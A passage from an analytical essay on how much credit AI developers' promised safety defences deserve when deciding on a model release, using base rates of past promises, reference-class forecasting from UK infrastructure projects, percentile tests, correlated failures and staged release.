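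The share of products in the spam test that caught over 99% of the spam can only be given as a range, because half of the tested products kept their results private. Of the 11 products with public results, nine (82%) reached that level. With the 11 private products included, the share lies between 9 of 22 (41%) and 20 of 22 (91%). A company that expects a poor score has a reason to prefer private testing, so the private products probably did no better than the public ones. That assumption lowers the upper bound from 91% to 82%.

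The narrower range depends on an extra assumption, which may be wrong. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, Manski describes a Law of Decreasing Credibility, under which conclusions become less believable as the analyst assumes more. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, also notes that some assumptions are more credible than others. A forecaster can therefore give the widest range first, then show how each added assumption narrows it, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. Manski adds that better data can ease the tradeoff between a narrow range and a credible one. For promised defences, getting better data mostly means finding the missing outcomes.

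As a last check, the forecaster recalculates the rate leaving out each case in turn, then each organisation. If leaving out one case changes the rate a lot, the rate mostly reflects that case.

### How far the rate in the case table moves

The eleven case histories can't pass every step, because nobody drew them from a fixed set of documents, no second person scored them, and the twelve-month default for undated promises was set after the outcomes were known. The remaining checks are possible, and they start from the finding that companies or legislatures released the defence by its original due date in three of the nine resolved cases.

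| Treatment | Share released on time |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Leave out any one case | 25% to 38% |
| Leave out all of OpenAI's cases | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Give each promiser equal weight | 28% |
| Count the text watermark and Article 50 as one case | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Add the two censored cases, as failures or as successes | 27% to 45% |
| Failures twice as likely to be on the list | 50% |
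| Failures three times as likely | 60% |
| Failures half as likely | 20% |
| Add 11 promises that the list missed, all failures or all successes | 14% to 73% |

No single case changes the rate much, and the doubts about shared causes change it by less than ten points. Cases missing from the list could change it far more. The last row is based on the assumption that the list includes half of all promises, and it also counts the two censored cases as unknown. The number of missing promises is unknown and may be much larger, which would widen the range.

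A list built largely from press coverage probably overrepresents failures, so the true on-time rate is more likely to be above 33% than below it. How far above is a guess. Anyone who needs a single figure could assume that failures are between one and two times as likely to be listed as successes, which gives a rate of 33% to 50%, and should say that this factor is an assumption.

The share of promised defences that performed as claimed is just as uncertain. Of the 11 promises, two are pending and four led to released defences marked "unclear". The share is 18% if all six count as failures and 73% if they all count as successes. Independent tests of the four unclear defences would narrow that range more than any statistical method could.

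### The objection that AI has changed the conditions

The strongest reason to distrust a list of cases going back to 2018 is that AI may now help build defences. Anthropic shipped Fable 5's safeguards a week after describing them as undeveloped. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that access to models like Mythos can help cyber defenders worldwide. If engineers now finish in weeks what used to take a year, the late defences of 2021 and 2023 are a poor guide to whether new ones will be on time.

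Faster engineering would have prevented few of the delays. Apple and OpenAI held back tools they said worked, both legislatures postponed their own deadlines, and nobody seems to have been working on Media Manager. Only age prediction, about a month late, looks like a project that faster programming might have delivered on time. The patching record supports the same conclusion, since Anthropic's models found flaws far faster than volunteers could fix them.

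Attackers have the same tools as defenders. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), a card-industry press release carried by Mammoth Times, says that fraud teams adopt the latest AI first because criminals are early adopters too. Worldwide losses fell about 2%, from 6.58 cents per $100 of card sales in 2023 to 6.43 cents in 2024, and the release projects only small declines over the next ten years. These figures predate the strongest current models, so they don't show whether there has been a sharper change since.

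The British figures also show fraud moving to where the detector is weaker. Card losses were flat in 2025, but losses from payments that criminals tricked people into making rose 19%, to £576.4 million. UK Finance notes that these scams are hard to stop because a victim who trusts the recipient will probably pay despite a warning. Spam filters are a more encouraging case. In the May 2026 test, phishers sent messages through trusted services such as Atlassian's Jira and from what was probably a hijacked Microsoft 365 account, and most filters still caught nearly everything.

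Several kinds of evidence would justify a separate class for recent promises. One is a boundary date chosen for a reason other than the outcomes, such as the month when a company began using AI agents for most of its safety engineering. The new class should also have a clearly different on-time rate for the same kind of defence at the same stage. Ideally, the forecaster would predict that difference before knowing the outcomes, then test it on new promises. Evidence that AI speeds up the step that used to cause the delay would also help.

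If the old rate is 33% and the new one is 60%, a forecaster needs about 50 resolved promises in each class to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the new rate were 80%, about 15 in each class would be enough, but the hand-made table has only nine in total.

Cutting the list to recent cases makes this worse. Of the five resolved promises announced since January 2024, one was on time. With the same prior as before, the 90% interval for the on-time rate runs from about 4% to 56%. Starting from January 2025 leaves a single resolved case, ChatGPT's age prediction. The recent promises in the table don't show defences arriving faster, but an improvement could easily go undetected with only five cases.

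Recent lists also favour short deadlines. A promise made in mid-2026 can be resolved by December only if it was due within months, so a list of recent resolved cases contains few of the harder, longer projects. Short periods can also mislead by chance. UK Finance's ratio of card fraud to turnover fell by 16% in 2018 and rose by 20% in 2019. Anyone who took the 2018 figure as the start of a steady decline would have been wrong within a year, although the ratio did fall by a third over the whole decade.

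Until there are enough recent cases, a forecaster can publish both the short list of recent cases and the long list that includes older ones, and use partial pooling to combine them. If the five recent cases count in full and the four older ones count half, the rate is two out of seven, or 29%. Leaving out the older cases lowers it to 20%, and counting them in full raises it to 33%. That 13-point difference is small compared with the range of rates that are possible because some promises are missing from the lists.

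## Turning the base rate into a discount on expected hardening

To turn an on-time rate into credit, a developer needs two more numbers: how many of the systems at risk will have the defence, and how much harm it prevents where somebody has installed it. The credit is then a product:

credit = harm expected without the defence × chance of arrival by the date needed × share of systems covered × share of harm prevented where installed

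Suppose a developer expects a new model to cause 10 units of harm a year, and its release threshold is 4. Planned hardening would cut that harm by 80%. If the developer assumes every system will have the fixes in time, it subtracts 8, gets 2 and releases the model.

Now suppose the hardening has a 0.45 chance of arriving on time, the rate calculated earlier from an invented record of nine promises, and will reach 60% of systems. The credit is 10 × 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.16. That leaves an expected harm of 7.84, nearly twice the threshold. The discount is the remaining 5.84 of the promised 8 units, or 73%.

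Even if the hardening were certain to arrive on time, this release would cause a harm of 5.2 at 60% coverage, and coverage would have to reach 75% to bring that down to 4. A filter on the developer's own servers has 100% coverage, so a 75% chance of arriving on time would be enough to bring the harm down to 4.

Coverage should be measured by share of harm rather than share of machines because, according to Ee and Kraprayoon, some organisations that run critical systems chronically underinvest in security. If the covered 60% of systems account for only 40% of the harm, the credit falls to 1.44 and the expected harm rises to 8.56. The result would be the same if those systems did account for 60% of the harm but a third of the blocked attackers moved on to unprotected systems.

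The share of harm prevented should come from a test rather than the maker's target, which can be far too high. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, compares the promised and actual benefits of 211 IT projects. The median project delivered what it had promised, but one in five fell short by at least 85%. Hardening that fell short by 85% would prevent 12% of the harm instead of 80%, leaving 8.8 units of harm even if it arrived on time everywhere.

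### Averages and percentiles

If the threshold were 8 instead of 4, the average harm of 7.84 would pass. But the actual harm will be either 5.2, if the hardening arrives, or 10, if it doesn't. The second outcome has a 55% chance, so a developer that relies on the average will probably exceed its own threshold by a quarter.

The release passes only if the chance of arrival is at least 42%. A record of nine promises can't distinguish 42% from 30%.

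Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), British transport planners should add the average overrun to a scheme's estimated cost when they judge whether it is worth building, and use figures such as the 80th percentile to decide how much money to hold in reserve. In the 2020 data, the average overrun for railways was 30% and the 80th percentile was 60%. A railway estimated at £100 million would therefore be judged as if it cost £130 million, and could need a budget of £160 million. The department has since published a newer edition, so the current figures may differ.

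A harm threshold is more like a reserve, because a developer can't make up for a disaster with a release that went well. To apply the 80th percentile, the developer finds the level that harm has an 80% chance of not exceeding. In the example that level is 10, so the hardening gets no credit. It would get none until its chance of arrival reached 80%, and then the full 4.8.

This rule is all-or-nothing because the example has only two outcomes. Delays vary more smoothly, so the developer can apply the percentile to the date instead. About half of the 1,318 IT projects in the UK government study finished late, and 80% overran by no more than 58%, so hardening promised in 12 months should earn credit only from month 19. For the 36 British projects among them, the 80th percentile was 140%, which would move the date to month 29. Both figures leave out abandoned projects, so the real dates would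 be later.

A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose a release has an 85% chance of causing 2 units of harm and a 15% chance of causing 100. The 80th percentile is 2, which is below a threshold of 4, but the average is 16.7. A developer should therefore release a model only if it passes both the percentile test and the average test.

### The example at the recorded rates

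The table replaces the invented numbers with rates from earlier sections. It keeps the harm of 10 units without the defence and the 80% reduction where somebody has installed it.

| Defence | Chance of arrival on time | Coverage | Average harm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the developer's servers, at the rate in the AI case histories | 33% | 100% | 7.3 |
| The same filter, if the case list overrepresents failures by a factor of two | 50% | 100% | 6.0 |
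| Hardening as punctual as the IT projects | 50% | 60% (assumed) | 7.6 |
| Software fixes from large vendors, at Project Zero's 90-day rate | 85% | 26% | 8.2 |
| Software fixes from volunteers, at the upper limit for Project Glasswing | 26% | 26% | 9.5 |
| A defence that has to be in wide use by its due date | 5% | 60% (assumed) | 9.8 |

The 26% coverage for software fixes is the share of actively exploited flaws that organisations had fully repaired in Verizon's data. By the deadline, volunteers had also fixed at most 26% of the flaws Anthropic reported, but the match is a coincidence. The 5% in the last row comes from adding the usual prior to the nine resolved case histories, in which no countermeasure reached wide use on time.

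None of these defences brings the harm anywhere near 4. Researchers forecasting carbon capture applied the same kind of discount to planned plants, and it also removed most of the promised capacity from their forecast.

Large vendors already fix flaws quickly, so a developer that relies on them would gain little by pressing them to work faster. If the vendors met every deadline, the average harm would fall from 8.2 to 7.9. Doubling the share of fixes that customers install would cut it to 6.5.

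Software fixes are also more predictable than a single monitor. When maintainers have thousands of flaws to repair, a rate of 26% means they will probably fix about a quarter of them. The rate is a worse guide to the harm, because an attacker needs only one open flaw. Repairing a quarter of the flaws may prevent much less than a quarter of the damage, in which case 9.5 is too low.

### Evidence about the particular case

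A base rate describes promises in general, but a developer may know something about a particular promise. A forecaster can account for that evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the evidence is among promises that developers kept than among those they broke.

Suppose outsiders had tested the defence before the announcement in 60% of kept promises but only 20% of broken ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A 0.45 chance of arrival is odds of 0.45 to 0.55, or 0.82. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2.45, or a probability of 0.71. The average harm falls from 7.84 to 6.6. The defence would still earn no credit under the 80th percentile rule, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 4.9.

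Evidence can also lower the chance. If the team has already missed its first milestone, and such misses are three times as common among broken promises as among kept ones, the chance drops from 0.45 to 0.21.

Too few AI promises have been resolved to measure these ratios, so for now they are guesses. Treating a working prototype as strong evidence would have misled a forecaster about OpenAI's text watermark and Apple's photo scanner, because the main doubt in both cases was whether the company would release the defence.

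The forecaster should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the reference class includes only defences that had outside tests, having had one is no reason to raise the estimate above the base rate.

Planners can justify a smaller uplift than the standard one by showing the Department for Transport a large database of similar schemes and cost estimates that independent experts have checked. Without such evidence, the Department does not expect them to go below the uplift for the next stage of planning. It also says that a particularly novel scheme may need a larger uplift, and many AI defences would fit that description.

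A detailed plan is weaker evidence of on-time delivery than it seems. In the 2020 data, the median overrun for rail projects was 19% at all three stages of planning, while the 80th percentile fell from 121% to 60% as planning advanced. The UK government study suggests that early estimates anchor later ones, so estimates for a typical project keep much of their original optimism. By analogy, a well-planned monitor may be less likely to arrive very late, but developers shouldn't assume that it will arrive on time.

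### Defences that fail together

A developer may promise several defences in the hope that at least one will arrive. If it promises three, each with a 0.45 chance of arriving, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that none arrives is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 17%. If all three depend on the same thing, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance that none arrives is still 55%.

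Correlation between the defences can decide whether the developer releases the model. Suppose all three do the same job, so that a second one adds nothing to the first. If they are independent, the harm averages 6.0 and has an 83% chance of being 5.2, so the release passes both tests against a threshold of 8. If they fail together, the average is again 7.84, which passes, but the 80th percentile is 10, which fails.

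Real cases usually fall between full independence and full dependence. If there is an even chance that a common cause decides all three outcomes, the chance that no countermeasure arrives is 36%, halfway between 17% and 55%, which is too high for the 80th percentile rule.

A bad month at one company could delay all three of its promised defences, just as it could distort a count of past promises. Delays to three patches from unrelated vendors are closer to independent, unless the same surge of reports has overloaded all three vendors. A forecaster should therefore treat one company's promises as a single promise unless there is a specific reason to separate them.

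### When the date moves

A filter on the developer's own model needs to be ready by the release date, but hardening needs to be ready by the day attackers get the capability from any source. A competitor may bring that day forward.

The survival curve gives the chance that a promised defence will have arrived by any date. It is based on 12 invented promises, each due 12 months after its announcement. The table assumes 60% coverage and an 80% reduction in harm.

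| Month in which attackers get the capability | Chance that the hardening has arrived | Average harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9% | 9.6 |
| 8 | 19% | 9.1 |
| 12 | 42% | 8.0 |
| 24 | 83% | 6.0 |

The first three rows match the earlier estimates of the adaptation buffer, which were eight months from Ee and Kraprayoon and six to twelve from Anthropic. Across that range, the chance that the hardening arrives in time ranges from 9% to 42%. A developer that considers both ends equally likely should use the midpoint, 26%.

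Installation time also brings the deadline forward. If organisations need about six weeks to install a fix, hardening that has to protect them by month 8 must be released by the middle of month 7. In this example, that reduces the chance of it arriving on time from 19% to 9%.

### Full credit, discounted credit or credit on delivery

A developer could give a promised defence full credit, subtracting everything it is supposed to prevent. It could discount that credit using the formula. Or it could give credit only for defences that already exist and have passed a test, and release the model in stages as defences arrive.

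The table shows each policy applied to the original example with a threshold of 4, assuming that harm is proportional to the share of potential users who have access. The developer gives access to as many users as the policy allows. The last two columns show the harm before the developer changes that share.

| Policy | Access on the first day | Harm if the hardening arrives | Harm if it does not |
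|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 100% | 5.2 | 10 |
| Discounted credit | 51% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Credit on delivery | 40% | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Full credit exceeds the threshold in both cases, because the developer has also overestimated coverage. Compared with credit on delivery, discounted credit gives another 11% of users access, but with a 55% chance that the developer exceeds its threshold by more than a quarter. That may be a reasonable trade for a nuisance such as spam, but it is a poor one for attacks on hospitals.

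Credit on delivery also becomes less restrictive as the defences arrive. Once the hardening covers 60% of systems, the developer can open the model to 77% of users without exceeding 4. At 75% coverage, it can open the model to everyone.

In practice, a developer would admit its least risky users first, so it could probably go beyond 40% on the first day. Anthropic did something like this with Claude Mythos Preview, as did OpenAI with Astra's strongest cyber functions. But one stolen account could give an attacker the same access as the vetted users.

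Staged release works only if the developer keeps control of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't limit access or take the model back. A developer that plans to publish should therefore wait until the defences already delivered are good enough for everyone to have the model, or withhold the weights.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using forecasts of harm to decide when to widen or narrow access. AI forecasting models would have read-only access to a developer's code, training runs and research notes, and would estimate the chance of specific disasters over periods from one month to a year. If the chance rose too high, a regulator would pause the work, which could resume once the forecast had stayed lower for a fixed period.

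Each forecast would have to be as precise as a betting contract. One of Abaluck's examples is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biosecurity safeguards. The difference between this forecast and one that assumed the safeguards were in place would be a direct estimate of the safeguards' credit.

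Abaluck does not claim this would work today. In his analysis, the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven human forecasters. He would first test them on events that happen more often, such as model release dates and benchmark scores. Promised safeguards would also be good tests, because most are due within a year or two. He leaves the thresholds for a pause to separate analysis, though he considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly too high.

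He uses forecasts because a dangerous capability may arrive before anyone has measured it. This supports a developer counting a danger as soon as it is likely, but a defence only once it is working. Errors in either estimate would then tend to delay a release rather than hurry it.

### The case against waiting

Holding a model back also delays its benefits, which Ee and Kraprayoon say may include lifesaving innovations. Suppose that full release would bring benefits worth 9 units a year. With average harm of 7.84, releasing the model now gains 1.16 a year on average. If the developer waits a year and then releases only if the hardening has arrived, it has a 45% chance of gaining 3.8 a year, which averages 1.71. Waiting therefore loses 1.16 in the first year and gains an extra 0.55 in each later year, so it is better only if the model stays in use for more than two years after that, and many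 AI models don't.

On averages alone, this is a strong argument for releasing the model. But the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed, and a threshold exists to protect the second group even when the total looks good. Staged release also recovers part of the loss. If the developer gives 40% of users access during the year of waiting, the benefits of waiting make up for the loss after about 15 months instead of two years.

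Another objection is that waiting leaves defenders without tools. SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarises a paper by David Mussington, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He argues that during a delay, attackers keep adopting new capabilities while defenders fail to build the expertise that they can gain only by using AI. Institutions that wait also have less influence over the standards that others are writing.

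Mussington's argument concerns institutions that put off using AI, not developers that put off releasing it. It supports giving defenders a model early, but doesn't imply that everyone should have it at the same time. He also wants defenders to keep human judgement and independent audit records in the process. The published summary of *The Deferral Trap* opens with Project Glasswing, a form of staged release.

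Early access can also raise the credit, because defenders who have the model may finish the hardening sooner and install it more widely. If early access increased the chance of arrival from 0.45 to 0.6 and coverage from 60% to 75%, the average harm would fall from 7.84 to 6.4.

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools for hospitals and utilities that can't use a model unaided. They point to a programme by the US health research agency ARPA-H that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. They also suggest that governments commit in advance to buying tools that meet set performance standards. Until hospitals are running these tools, a developer should discount them like any other promised countermeasure.

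The third objection is that rivals will release their models anyway, so withholding this one achieves little if attackers can do the same damage with another. The formula can account for this by counting only the harm that the release adds. Suppose rival models would cause 3 of the 10 units anyway. The release then adds 7, which falls to 5.5 after the discounted credit for hardening. For that figure to fall to 4, rival models would have to account for about 4.9 of the 10 units.

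This argument is dangerous because every developer can make it. If three companies each expect the other two to release, each can conclude that its own release adds almost no harm, and together they cause the full harm. One remedy is to count a rival's model only once it is available and somebody has tested its capabilities. If it is as capable as the developer's own model, the developer has a fair case for releasing, although the hardening is by then already late.

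### Promises written to beat the discount

Developers who know that a forecaster will halve their promises may promise twice as much. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, raises the same worry about planners, who might become more optimistic because they expect someone to adjust their forecasts.

Park's results suggest that British planners did not lower their estimates enough to cancel the benefit of the uplift. If they had, overruns should have stayed close to their earlier level. The government made reference-class forecasting mandatory for large projects in 2003. The average overrun was 5% for 39 transport projects approved after that, compared with 38% for 50 earlier public projects. Of the later projects, 62% finished within budget, although the budgets were supposed to give them only an even chance. In the United States, which did not use the method,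 53% of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70%.

The comparison has weaknesses, since Park left out cancelled projects and the earlier average comes from a separate study that was not limited to transport. But the British system also makes inflated promises less useful, because the ministry, not the promoter, has the final say on the uplift.

For AI defences, the formula limits what a developer can gain by exaggerating. With a 0.45 chance of arrival, even a promise of perfect protection for every system receives a credit of only 4.5. That leaves 5.5, which is still above the threshold of 4.

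A developer could still cheat in two ways. It could promise more defences. Three supposedly independent promises of perfect protection would lower the average harm to 1.7, which is another reason to treat one company's promises as a single promise. The developer could also promise earlier dates. If the forecaster adds 58% to the announced schedule, cutting the promised time from 12 months to six moves the forecast from month 19 to about month 9. Forecasters can guard against this by comparing the promise with how long similar defences took.

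A developer that breaks its inflated promises will also damage its own record, but slowly. If it had kept four of nine promises and then missed the next five, its estimated rate of keeping promises would fall from 0.45 to 0.30. By then it would have released several models justified by those promises.

Penalties could work faster. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021) reports proposals to reward accurate forecasters with bonuses, allow lawsuits against those whose forecasts are badly wrong, and have several independent auditors check a project during and after the work. Flyvbjerg also wants penalties for misleading forecasts, possibly including criminal ones.

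Penalties for missed dates may also punish honest engineers who were unlucky, and developers might respond by promising nothing. Punishing concealment would be fairer. Abaluck proposes heavy fines, loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal liability for developers that deliberately hide information from the forecasting models. With access to internal records, those forecasting models could detect whether anyone was working on a promised defence. This might have shown early on whether OpenAI was building Media Manager.

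Giving developers credit for a defence only once they deliver it removes their reason to exaggerate what they promise. They could still exaggerate how well the finished defence works, but outsiders can test that before giving credit.
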